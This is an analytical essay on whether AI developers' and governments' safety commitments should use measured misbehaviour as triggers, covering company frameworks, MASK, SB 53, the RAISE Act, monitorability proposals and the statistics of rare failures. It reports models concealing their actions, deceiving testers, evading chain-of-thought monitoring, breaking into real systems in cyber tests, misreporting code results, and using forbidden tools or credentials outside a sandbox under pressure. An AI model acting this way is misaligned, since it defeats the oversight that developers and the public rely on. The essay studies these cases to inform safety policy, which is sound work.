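For automated research, Anthropic recommends the same sorts of evidence "to a greater degree", plus an argument that developers haven't trained dangerous goals into their models, on purpose or by accident, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. By that stage AI systems may be doing much of the research that the risk assessment depends on, so Anthropic wants assessors to consider carefully whether the models have manipulated the evidence.

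These are recommendations for the whole industry, however. In the misalignment row, Anthropic's own plan is to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It also expects to meet the industry standard but doesn't guarantee that it will, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

### Sabotage risk reports

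The earlier policy had a firmer requirement. Once a model could automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models as practice, before it had to. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered the models that the company had deployed in the summer of 2025 and concluded that the risk of their contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low, but not fully negligible. An internal team and METR reviewed the report, with access to the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. Anthropic also argued that its conclusion would apply to future models within a specified range, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot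 Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the first in February 2026, for Opus 4.6, although it had found the model to be below the threshold. As it had with biological weapons in 2025, Anthropic acted before it had proof of the capability. The burden was lighter this time, because writing a report is much easier than delaying a model.

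Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 rests on three claims. First, there was little reason to expect dangerous goals, given experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty researchers had in deliberately making subtly misaligned models. Second, the alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals and only limited, context-dependent misbehaviour. Third, Opus 4.6 was not capable of undermining that assessment.

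Anthropic therefore still relies on an inability argument. It once argued that a model's aims did not matter because the model could not cause a catastrophe, but now argues that findings about those aims are reliable because the model cannot fool the people who study them. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examined the model's ability to keep secrets and to reason in ways that people cannot follow, among other capabilities.

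Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August extends the same argument. Its opening claim is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic then divides possible misalignment into what it has already seen and what it may have missed, and argues about each part separately:

| Misalignment | Why Anthropic expects little harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
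|---|---|---|
| Already known | The known problems would do little harm | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, present only in some contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Alignment evidence matters most in the middle row. Anthropic is least confident there that its safeguards would work, so it has to rely on the claim that the problem doesn't exist. That claim depends on the models having no strong covert capabilities, because otherwise a clean record could mean they had hidden their misbehaviour. Anthropic lists this dependence among the limitations of its case, and also warns that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

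### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also put capability first. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind defines two levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the lower level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. The main safeguard at this level is automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. The higher level is for models that might undermine control even under such monitoring. DeepMind said that safeguards for this level needed further research, and it called the whole approach exploratory.

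DeepMind added a more familiar requirement for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Before releasing such a model or using it internally at large scale, the company reviews a safety case showing that the risks are manageable. The requirement is close to Anthropic's misalignment row, though DeepMind's trigger depends more on the model's abilities and less on how much people rely on it.

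The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no separate threshold for misalignment. Its formal thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It lists sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) and the undermining of safeguards as research categories, which OpenAI studies without fixed thresholds. OpenAI considers alignment when a model has crossed a formal threshold and it must judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. To address the risk that the model itself is misaligned, the framework suggests that OpenAI could show, for example, that the model follows instructions reliably, shows few signs of deception or scheming, or lacks the autonomy to do serious harm. OpenAI could therefore rely on a model's inability to do serious harm even after the model has crossed a capability threshold.

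In these provisions, none of the three companies names a rate or type of misbehaviour that would by itself require a response. DeepMind comes closest to naming a response in advance, because it says what kind of monitoring should follow. OpenAI gives the clearest list of acceptable claims about alignment, and Anthropic has published by far the most detailed attempts to make the argument.

### Who has to prove what

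A behavioural trigger would assign the burden of proof differently. Suppose a developer promised to withdraw a model from internal use if it disabled its monitoring in more than one in a thousand test runs. The developer could keep using the model until someone produced that result, even if the tests were too few or too unrealistic to establish the true rate.

If a capability trigger makes alignment a condition for continuing, the developer must show that the model is aligned once it reaches the capability threshold, even if no one has caught it misbehaving. If the evidence is inconclusive, the restriction applies. On paper, this is stricter than a trigger that depends on observed misbehaviour. It is also better suited to models that might hide misbehaviour, because a clean test record is not automatically sufficient.

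It is less strict in practice, partly because the developer judges its own argument. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must also approve if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors. Outside review is still developing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August argument for METR using only the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. However, a reviewer who sees only the report cannot check whether it leaves out something important. METR had much better access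 for its November review of automated research, when Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data.

Requiring a "strong argument" also doesn't specify what evidence would make the argument fail. Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions of it had, in rare cases, actively concealed what they were doing. Anthropic called this undesirable but judged that it did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm. That may well be correct, since cutting corners to finish a task is different from pursuing a hidden goal. But Anthropic had not said beforehand how much concealment would have changed its conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence met a standard or the company adjusted its argument to fit the evidence. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and the policy doesn't require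 any particular response to that change.

Inconclusive evidence about its own models would oblige Anthropic to delay in only a few circumstances. If it has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or delay development and deployment for as long as it keeps a significant lead. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Both cases require good evidence about other companies, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack. Without that evidence, Anthropic would be free to continue even if it were uncertain about the risks of its own models.

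## Which behavioural triggers have companies and governments already written?

Companies and governments have written a few behavioural triggers since 2025, but all of them leave important parts unspecified and some require only a report. xAI made a limit on its models' dishonesty a condition of deployment, then removed it within a year. The European Union lets developers include propensities in the thresholds they set for themselves. California and New York require developers to tell the state about certain kinds of deception by their models. OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to show that they can monitor their models before going beyond a shared limit, but it hasn't said how good the monitoring must be.

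### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Most developers do not name a rate of misbehaviour that would stop a release. xAI did in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, which described deception and sycophancy as propensities that might add to the risk of losing control of a model. For deception, its criterion for deploying a system was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025).

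MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a public benchmark that tests whether a model will say something it believes to be false. Testers first ask a question neutrally to find out what the model believes, then pressure the model to lie and compare the two answers. For example, a model might say, when asked neutrally, that a diet pill does not work. Testers might then ask it to play the manufacturer's press officer and reply to a journalist who asks whether the pill works. If the model now says that it does, the answer counts as a lie.

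Comparing the answers separates lying from being wrong. A model that believes the pill works and recommends it is mistaken but honest. xAI gives this as a reason for using the benchmark, since larger models may be more accurate without being more honest. The *MASK* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, describes a set of 1,000 questions that measures dishonesty as the rate at which the model lies.

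AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* soon criticised the limit, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. There is a good case for this view. A model that lies for a diet pill manufacturer is doing what the prompt pushed it to do. That is a different fault from deceiving the developer to pursue an aim that nobody gave it. A model with a hidden aim could answer every MASK question honestly and pass.

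A bad MASK score would still be useful to a developer. People increasingly rely on AI agents to report what they have done, and an agent that readily lies under pressure may also lie about a task it failed to finish. MASK is therefore more useful for finding a reason to distrust a model than for showing that the model is safe.

The 50 percent limit is also hard to defend. A model that lied on 49 percent of the questions would have met the condition. The limit was ten times looser than the one the same framework set for dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, which required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because MASK is designed to draw out lies and a model would probably lie much less often in ordinary use. But xAI did not explain its choice, which might have reflected a judgment about risk or only what existing models could achieve.

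The condition had an unusually clear trigger and test, and its implied response was that xAI would not deploy a system that failed. xAI did not say who would run the test, whether an outsider would check the result, or whether "deployment" included use inside the company, where a dishonest model could tamper with research. It also did not say whether testers would include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation. xAI uses that prompt to tell its models not to deceive people, so a model might pass only because of that instruction. The company warned that a model might behave differently if it recognised a test, but the condition did not account for this.

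xAI (2025) kept the condition in a new version dated 30 December, which it wrote to comply with a new Californian law. It also repeated an earlier promise to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 contains neither MASK nor any other numerical limit. xAI (2026) still lists deception as a concerning propensity, and says that it trains its models against deception and tests them with behavioural evaluations, simulated deployments and monitoring after release. It does not name the evaluations or say what result would be too high.

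The new version is stricter in one respect, because xAI must now find the risks acceptable before it develops, releases or uses a model, while the old condition covered only deployment. But the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Replacing one weak benchmark with a range of evidence could be an improvement, and a careful assessor might well stop a model that would have passed on MASK. However, nobody outside the company can say what evidence would lead it to stop, whereas anyone could have run the public MASK questions on a released model and compared the result with xAI's limit. This was the second time xAI had dropped numbers from its policy. In August 2025, it left its draft's capability thresholds out of the final framework.

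### Propensities in the EU Code of Practice

xAI took much of the new framework's terminology from the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. It requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

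For each of these risks, the developer sets "systemic risk tiers", the Code's version of thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the current model has reached. The developer must define them by capabilities, but may add propensities, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. A tier for loss of control could therefore combine a model's ability to evade monitoring with how often it tries to, but could not depend only on how often it tries.

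Propensities under the Code include misalignment with human intentions or values, a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, resistance to having goals changed, and collusion with other AI systems. A developer must consider these when it looks for sources of risk, whether or not it writes them into a tier.

Reaching a tier does not automatically stop anything. The developer must outline in advance which safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that reaches that tier. It then uses the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must stop developing, selling and using the model until it has reduced the risk, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model. It must then assess the risk again.

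That is close to a complete if-then commitment, with a trigger, a response and an exit condition. Its weakness is that the developer writes the terms. xAI says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but its public framework does not define those tiers. The company may have given regulators more detail, but as far as the public can tell, it no longer has any numerical limit on a propensity, though it had one before it adopted the Code's terminology.

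The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for these models through its AI Office. Companies that have signed the Code send the office their frameworks and a report on each model. Under the Act, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand information, evaluate models itself, and require companies to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

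These powers are much stronger than anything behind a voluntary policy, but they do little to encourage behavioural triggers. The Commission cannot penalise a company for leaving propensities out of its tiers, because the Code makes them optional. Including a precise limit gives the AI Office something definite to check, so a cautious legal department might advise against it. The Code would probably need to require at least one behavioural measure for loss of control before many companies published one.

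### Deception as a reportable incident in California

California has gone further in one way, by writing a model's behaviour into the trigger. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". A California State Assembly committee analysis lists four kinds: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring".

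Deception is the only one of the four that a developer must report before anyone has come to harm, so only it could serve as an early warning. The legislature limited the requirement to deception that happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

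Leaving out evaluations is sensible because researchers deliberately build situations that tempt models to deceive, and a developer that tested its models thoroughly would otherwise have to file far more reports than one that hardly tested. But much of the evidence about deception comes from these tests, so the law excludes a good deal of what developers know about it. A borderline case is a model that deceives its testers during an ordinary test of programming skill. That incident would seem to count, because nobody designed the test to elicit deception.

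SB 53 also excludes cases without a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

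The developer makes the first judgment about whether an act of deception raises that risk, and two careful developers could disagree. If a developer judged a case of concealment as leniently as Anthropic judged the one in Claude Mythos Preview, it would probably have nothing to report under SB 53.

When the trigger is met, the developer must send a report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It has 15 days from discovering the incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The duty to report does not oblige the developer to withdraw the model, stop training it or add a safeguard, so there is no restriction to lift and no exit condition.

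Officials do not have to act on the report either. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, allows the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security. For the public, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary that combines the incidents, according to Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm. Readers might learn from it that deception had occurred, but not which company's model was responsible.

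A report can still be useful. Companies are more likely to accept a duty to describe misbehaviour than a duty to stop because of it, and a state that receives several similar reports could use them to write a better law. A company may also find it hard to keep treating an incident as minor after telling the government that the incident demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe. But these benefits depend on decisions that people would make after seeing the evidence, which an if-then commitment is supposed to avoid.

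SB 53 could do more through its other main provision, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, two days after xAI renewed its condition on dishonesty. From that date until xAI dropped the condition, it could have faced a penalty in California for deploying a model that lied on more than half of the MASK questions. A company's own behavioural trigger can thus carry a heavier legal consequence than the one the legislature wrote. But a company can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

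### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than SB 53. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, the bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The bill also had a wider behavioural trigger. Developers would have had to report a model that acted on its own, without a user's request, if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if the model had not deceived anyone.

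Neither provision survived in that form. In October 2025, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that amendments requested by New York's governor before signing might bring the Act closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing amendments with the legislature. The amended Act does not ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, and its definition of an incident closely follows California's, including the clause on deception.

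The main difference is that a developer in New York must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The Act also creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. As in California, a developer that reports being deceived by its model can keep using the model.

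### OpenAI's proposal to test monitorability

OpenAI has proposed a much heavier response. *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026 by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the test for passing the first limit would focus on monitorability, or whether developers can reliably track what a model is doing.

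The idea goes back to two essays by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In the first, *An Alien Mind* (2026), he explained why the company was losing confidence in its main method of checking on its models. Reasoning models work through a problem in words before they answer, and a person or another model can read this "chain of thought". OpenAI trains its models on the results of their reasoning and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its chain of thought. Reading the chain of thought lets OpenAI watch the part of a model's ability that comes from reasoning in words, but it cannot reveal a tendency that the model can act on without such reasoning.

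Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing" for several reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without reasoning in words. He hoped that better training would help, as would monitors that use a model's internal activity as well as its words. He still expected confidence in monitoring to be a growing constraint on AI progress.

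OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra performed better than earlier models but was also better at avoiding monitoring. Pachocki described it as significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both claims can be true, because a developer may make a model behave better while losing the means to confirm it. A monitorability requirement would catch this loss, which a trigger based only on observed misbehaviour would miss, because the developer must keep showing that it would notice any misbehaviour.

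In the same essay, Pachocki called for company policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to become "widely mandated safety bars", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. This would move the check earlier, from release to training. OpenAI described a full safety case as a goal and offered only early guidelines.

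The second essay, published on 22 November, supplied a way to say where a limit lies. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), let p be the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. The model's average loss is

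L = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all the tokens,

and its perplexity is e^L. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Perplexity itself cannot go below 1, so these figures must be its logarithm, L. If they are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the right token rose from about 37 percent to about 45 percent.

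Under Pachocki's plan, developers would promise not to exceed limits based on perplexity and other measurements. According to Stanciuc, the promise would hold until they understood what their models were doing and had better tools for watching them, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Developers would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims.

The trigger is therefore still a capability threshold, though a very general one, and monitorability is the exit condition. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's requirement for a strong argument about misalignment does. But here every developer would face the same limit, and a developer that could not meet the condition would have to stop, whatever its competitors were doing.

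Perplexity has two problems as a trigger. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's figures but pointed out that they measure only pretraining, the first stage of building a model. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because most of its progress in between came from later training and from reasoning. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2. Scores also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens and what text it uses, so a limit set for one company may mean something different for another. According to Faisal, Pachocki acknowledges both problems and proposes using other evaluations as well.

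*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) offers a better argument for using perplexity as the trigger. The post collects evidence that models with better perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading it. If so, the trigger tracks one cause of the problem that the exit condition is meant to address. But changes to a model's design can also increase how much it does without written reasoning, so two models with the same perplexity might differ in how easy they are to monitor.

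The most important gap is the lack of a pass mark. Developers could agree that a model must be monitorable and still disagree about almost every case, since monitors catch some misbehaviour and miss the rest. A usable standard would need to specify which kinds of misbehaviour a monitor must detect and what share it may miss. draganover asks every developer to publish, as OpenAI has done, how long a task its models can complete without written reasoning. An agreement could also set a maximum for that length, though a model below it might still write reasoning that misleads its monitors.

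OpenAI may have had reason to leave the threshold unspecified. In September Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. A strict threshold might soon stop OpenAI's own next model, while a lenient one would not stop any developer. Choosing a number is also difficult while monitoring methods are changing. But it will be harder to agree on how much monitoring is enough once a company has a finished model that falls slightly short.

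The proposal has no enforcement either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen if one did not. Pachocki had at least suggested auditors and public bodies in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals for legislation on the same day as OpenAI's post, but Altman and Brockman did not mention a role for governments. As of early December 2026, no developer, including OpenAI, can yet be said to have kept or broken the shared commitment that OpenAI described.

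The table compares the five texts by the six parts of a commitment.

| Part | MASK condition (2025, since dropped) | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Monitorability proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Dishonesty rate of one half or more | Tiers that the developer sets; propensities optional | Deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Closely follows SB 53 | A shared capability limit; **level blank** |
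| Test | MASK; conditions of testing blank | Developer's choice of evaluations | **Blank** | **Blank** | Perplexity and other evaluations, not named |
| Response | No deployment | Reduce the risk before proceeding | Report only | Report only | Do not pass the limit |
| Deadline | Before deployment | Before proceeding | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | Before passing the limit; **start date blank** |
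| Judge | **Blank** | Developer, with the AI Office as enforcer | Developer, with the Attorney General as enforcer | Developer, with the state as enforcer | **Blank** |
| Exit condition | **Blank**, presumably a lower score | Risk acceptable by the developer's own criteria | None, as nothing is restricted | None, as nothing is restricted | Monitorability; **pass mark blank** |

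## Can a measured propensity bear the weight of a trigger?

A measured propensity can support a trigger if the misbehaviour is common enough to appear in a test and the limit isn't too close to the model's true rate. A bad score is then a sound reason to stop. A good score is weaker evidence, because the test may have been too short or left out the situations where the model misbehaves, or the developer may have trained the model to pass it.

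Suppose a developer promises not to let an AI agent work on the company's own code if the agent uses passwords nobody gave it in 5 percent or more of test scenarios. This limit is one-tenth of the limit xAI set for dishonesty on MASK, and some current models score only a little below 5 percent on a similar test.

### Misbehaviour too rare for the test

An agent that sabotages one task in 100,000 would almost certainly pass a test with 1,000 scenarios. A company that gave it a million tasks could still expect about ten acts of sabotage.

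A short calculation gives the highest rate of misbehaviour that is still compatible with a clean test. Let p be the probability that the agent misbehaves in any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

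When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound is about 0.3 percent, which would allow 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean trials.

Anthropic had to search for rare events of this kind in 2026, after Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. That search found three incidents, or one in 47,000 transcripts. Anthropic later found a fourth that the search had missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which makes four in 481 million,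 or about one in 120 million.

The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, but the models did not behave any better. Only about 2 percent of the larger set showed signs of internet access, so in most of those transcripts Claude probably had no chance to break into anything. A misbehaviour rate means little unless it counts only the cases where the model had an opportunity to misbehave. The four incidents also weren't independent, since they all happened in tests that the same outside partner had built.

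The best available remedy is to test the model on a very large sample of realistic work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's method. OpenAI takes real conversations with an existing model, removes the last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. Other models then grade the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. If OpenAI releases the new model, it runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results with its forecast.

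OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least that much between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. For disallowed content, it was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses.

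Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. OpenAI predicted that this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but the actual rate was 35.2. If the limit had been 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed based on the forecast and then misbehaved at more than three times the permitted rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can probably reduce.

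OpenAI also does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. That limit is still about 600 times lower than the bound from 1,000 clean trials, and low enough to measure many ordinary faults.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to estimate even rarer behaviour. For each test question, it estimates the probability that the model will respond harmfully, which can be above zero even if no harmful response appears in the test. It then measures how the largest of these probabilities grow as the number of questions rises, and extends the trend to deployments too large to test. This works only if future users ask the same sorts of questions as past ones and the trend continues. Testers can instead search for inputs that make a model misbehave, but they may find cases too unusual to matter or miss ones that matter.

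None of these methods can show that a model will never sabotage anything. If a single act could be catastrophic, a commitment cannot depend on a measured rate alone.

### Scores near the limit

Chance also matters when misbehaviour is common enough to measure. With 200 scenarios and a 5 percent limit, an agent meets the trigger if it fails in 10 or more. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of exactly k failures is

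C(200, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(200 − k),

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to pick k scenarios out of 200. Adding up these chances from k = 10 to k = 200 gives the probability that the agent meets the trigger.

An agent with a true rate of 3.1 percent, well below the limit, would still meet the trigger in about one test in ten. An agent with a true rate of 8 percent would pass without meeting it in 3.7 percent of tests.

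The developer could instead take on the burden of proof by promising to stop unless the test shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 5 percent. With 200 scenarios, this rule allows at most four failures. The table compares the two rules.

| Agent's true rate | Chance of stopping it at 10 or more failures | Chance of stopping it at 5 or more failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 10% | 75% |
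| 5% | 55% | 97% |
| 8% | 96% | More than 99.9% |

The stricter rule almost never passes the worst agent, but it stops an acceptable one three times out of four. A company that expected so many false alarms would have good reason not to make the promise, or to look for a way out of it later.

Repeated testing makes both errors more likely. If a developer tests five models, each with a true rate of 3.1 percent, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one will reach 10 failures. If it instead tests ten versions of a model, each with a true rate of 8 percent, and keeps any that pass, there is a 32 percent chance that it will have at least one to release.

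The simplest remedy is a longer test. With 2,000 scenarios and the trigger still at 5 percent, a model with a true rate of 3.1 percent would set off the trigger in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests, and a model with a true rate of 8 percent would fail to set it off in fewer than 1 in 10,000. The stricter rule also becomes practical, because the model at 3.1 percent would satisfy it in more than 99 percent of tests.

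However, the scenarios must really be different. If a developer writes ten versions of each of 200 situations, a model that fails one version will often fail the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the 2,000 scenarios provide only about as much information as 360 independent ones.

A longer test also doesn't correct the grader's mistakes. Suppose an automated grader catches every real failure but also flags 2 percent of clean runs. It would raise a true rate of 3.1 percent to a measured rate of just over 5 percent, and running more scenarios would only make the wrong estimate more precise. People can check the flagged runs, but they make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) initially mistook some of a grader's flags against Claude Fable 5.2 for bugs, but closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers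 in its own code.

### The same model under pressure

The calculations so far assume that a model has one true rate of misbehaviour. In practice, the rate depends on what the model is doing and what it has been told. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes.

Each of their 979 scenarios gives a model a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions explicitly forbid using the harmful one. The scenarios cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and attempts by an AI system to copy itself or gain resources. The tools are simulated, so the test can measure what a model would choose to do with an ability it doesn't have.

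The safe tool always returns an error, and the model learns that the error isn't its fault. It can keep trying, give up, or use the harmful tool. Meanwhile it receives up to twelve messages of increasing urgency. There are six types of pressure, including deadlines, financial losses and threats to the model's own survival, and 5,874 tasks in all. The score is the share of tasks in which the model uses the harmful tool.

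Without pressure, most models with safety training had scores close to zero. Under pressure, the average across twelve models was 46.9 percent, according to Scale AI's *PropensityBench* results page. Scores ranged from 10.5 percent for OpenAI's o3 to 79 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models often said that a tool was unsafe and then used it. When the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names but kept the warnings about their consequences, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent.

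With a 5 percent limit, therefore, most of the safety-trained models would have passed without pressure, and all twelve would have failed under pressure. With a 20 percent limit, o4-mini would have passed under one set of names and failed under the other. The developer would have to choose the test conditions as carefully as the limit.

One reasonable objection to using scores measured under pressure is that the test conditions are unusual. Real tools fail, but usually not every time while a manager sends a dozen increasingly desperate messages. The score also counts any use of the harmful tool during the whole exchange, so it can be much higher than the model's chance of giving in to a single message. A model with a constant 5 percent chance of giving in after each of twelve messages would score 46 percent.

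The high scores are still useful as a stress test because they show that good behaviour in calm conditions can depend on a tool's name or on the task going smoothly. But they don't measure how often a model would misuse a tool in ordinary work. A trigger could use either a stress-test result or an estimate of ordinary misuse, as long as people don't mistake one for the other.

### Anthropic's sandbox test

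A test by Anthropic showed a clearer difference between models. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps an agent away from other computer systems, and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

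If Anthropic had promised not to release a model that scored 5 percent or more on this test, it would have had to hold back Mythos 5 and could have released the other two. Any limit from 4 to 38 percent would have given the same result. With a limit of 3.2 percent, Mythos 5.2 would have passed and Opus 5.5 would have failed, over a difference that is probably meaningless. To detect a real difference that small four times out of five, Anthropic would need about 120,000 independent scenarios for each model.

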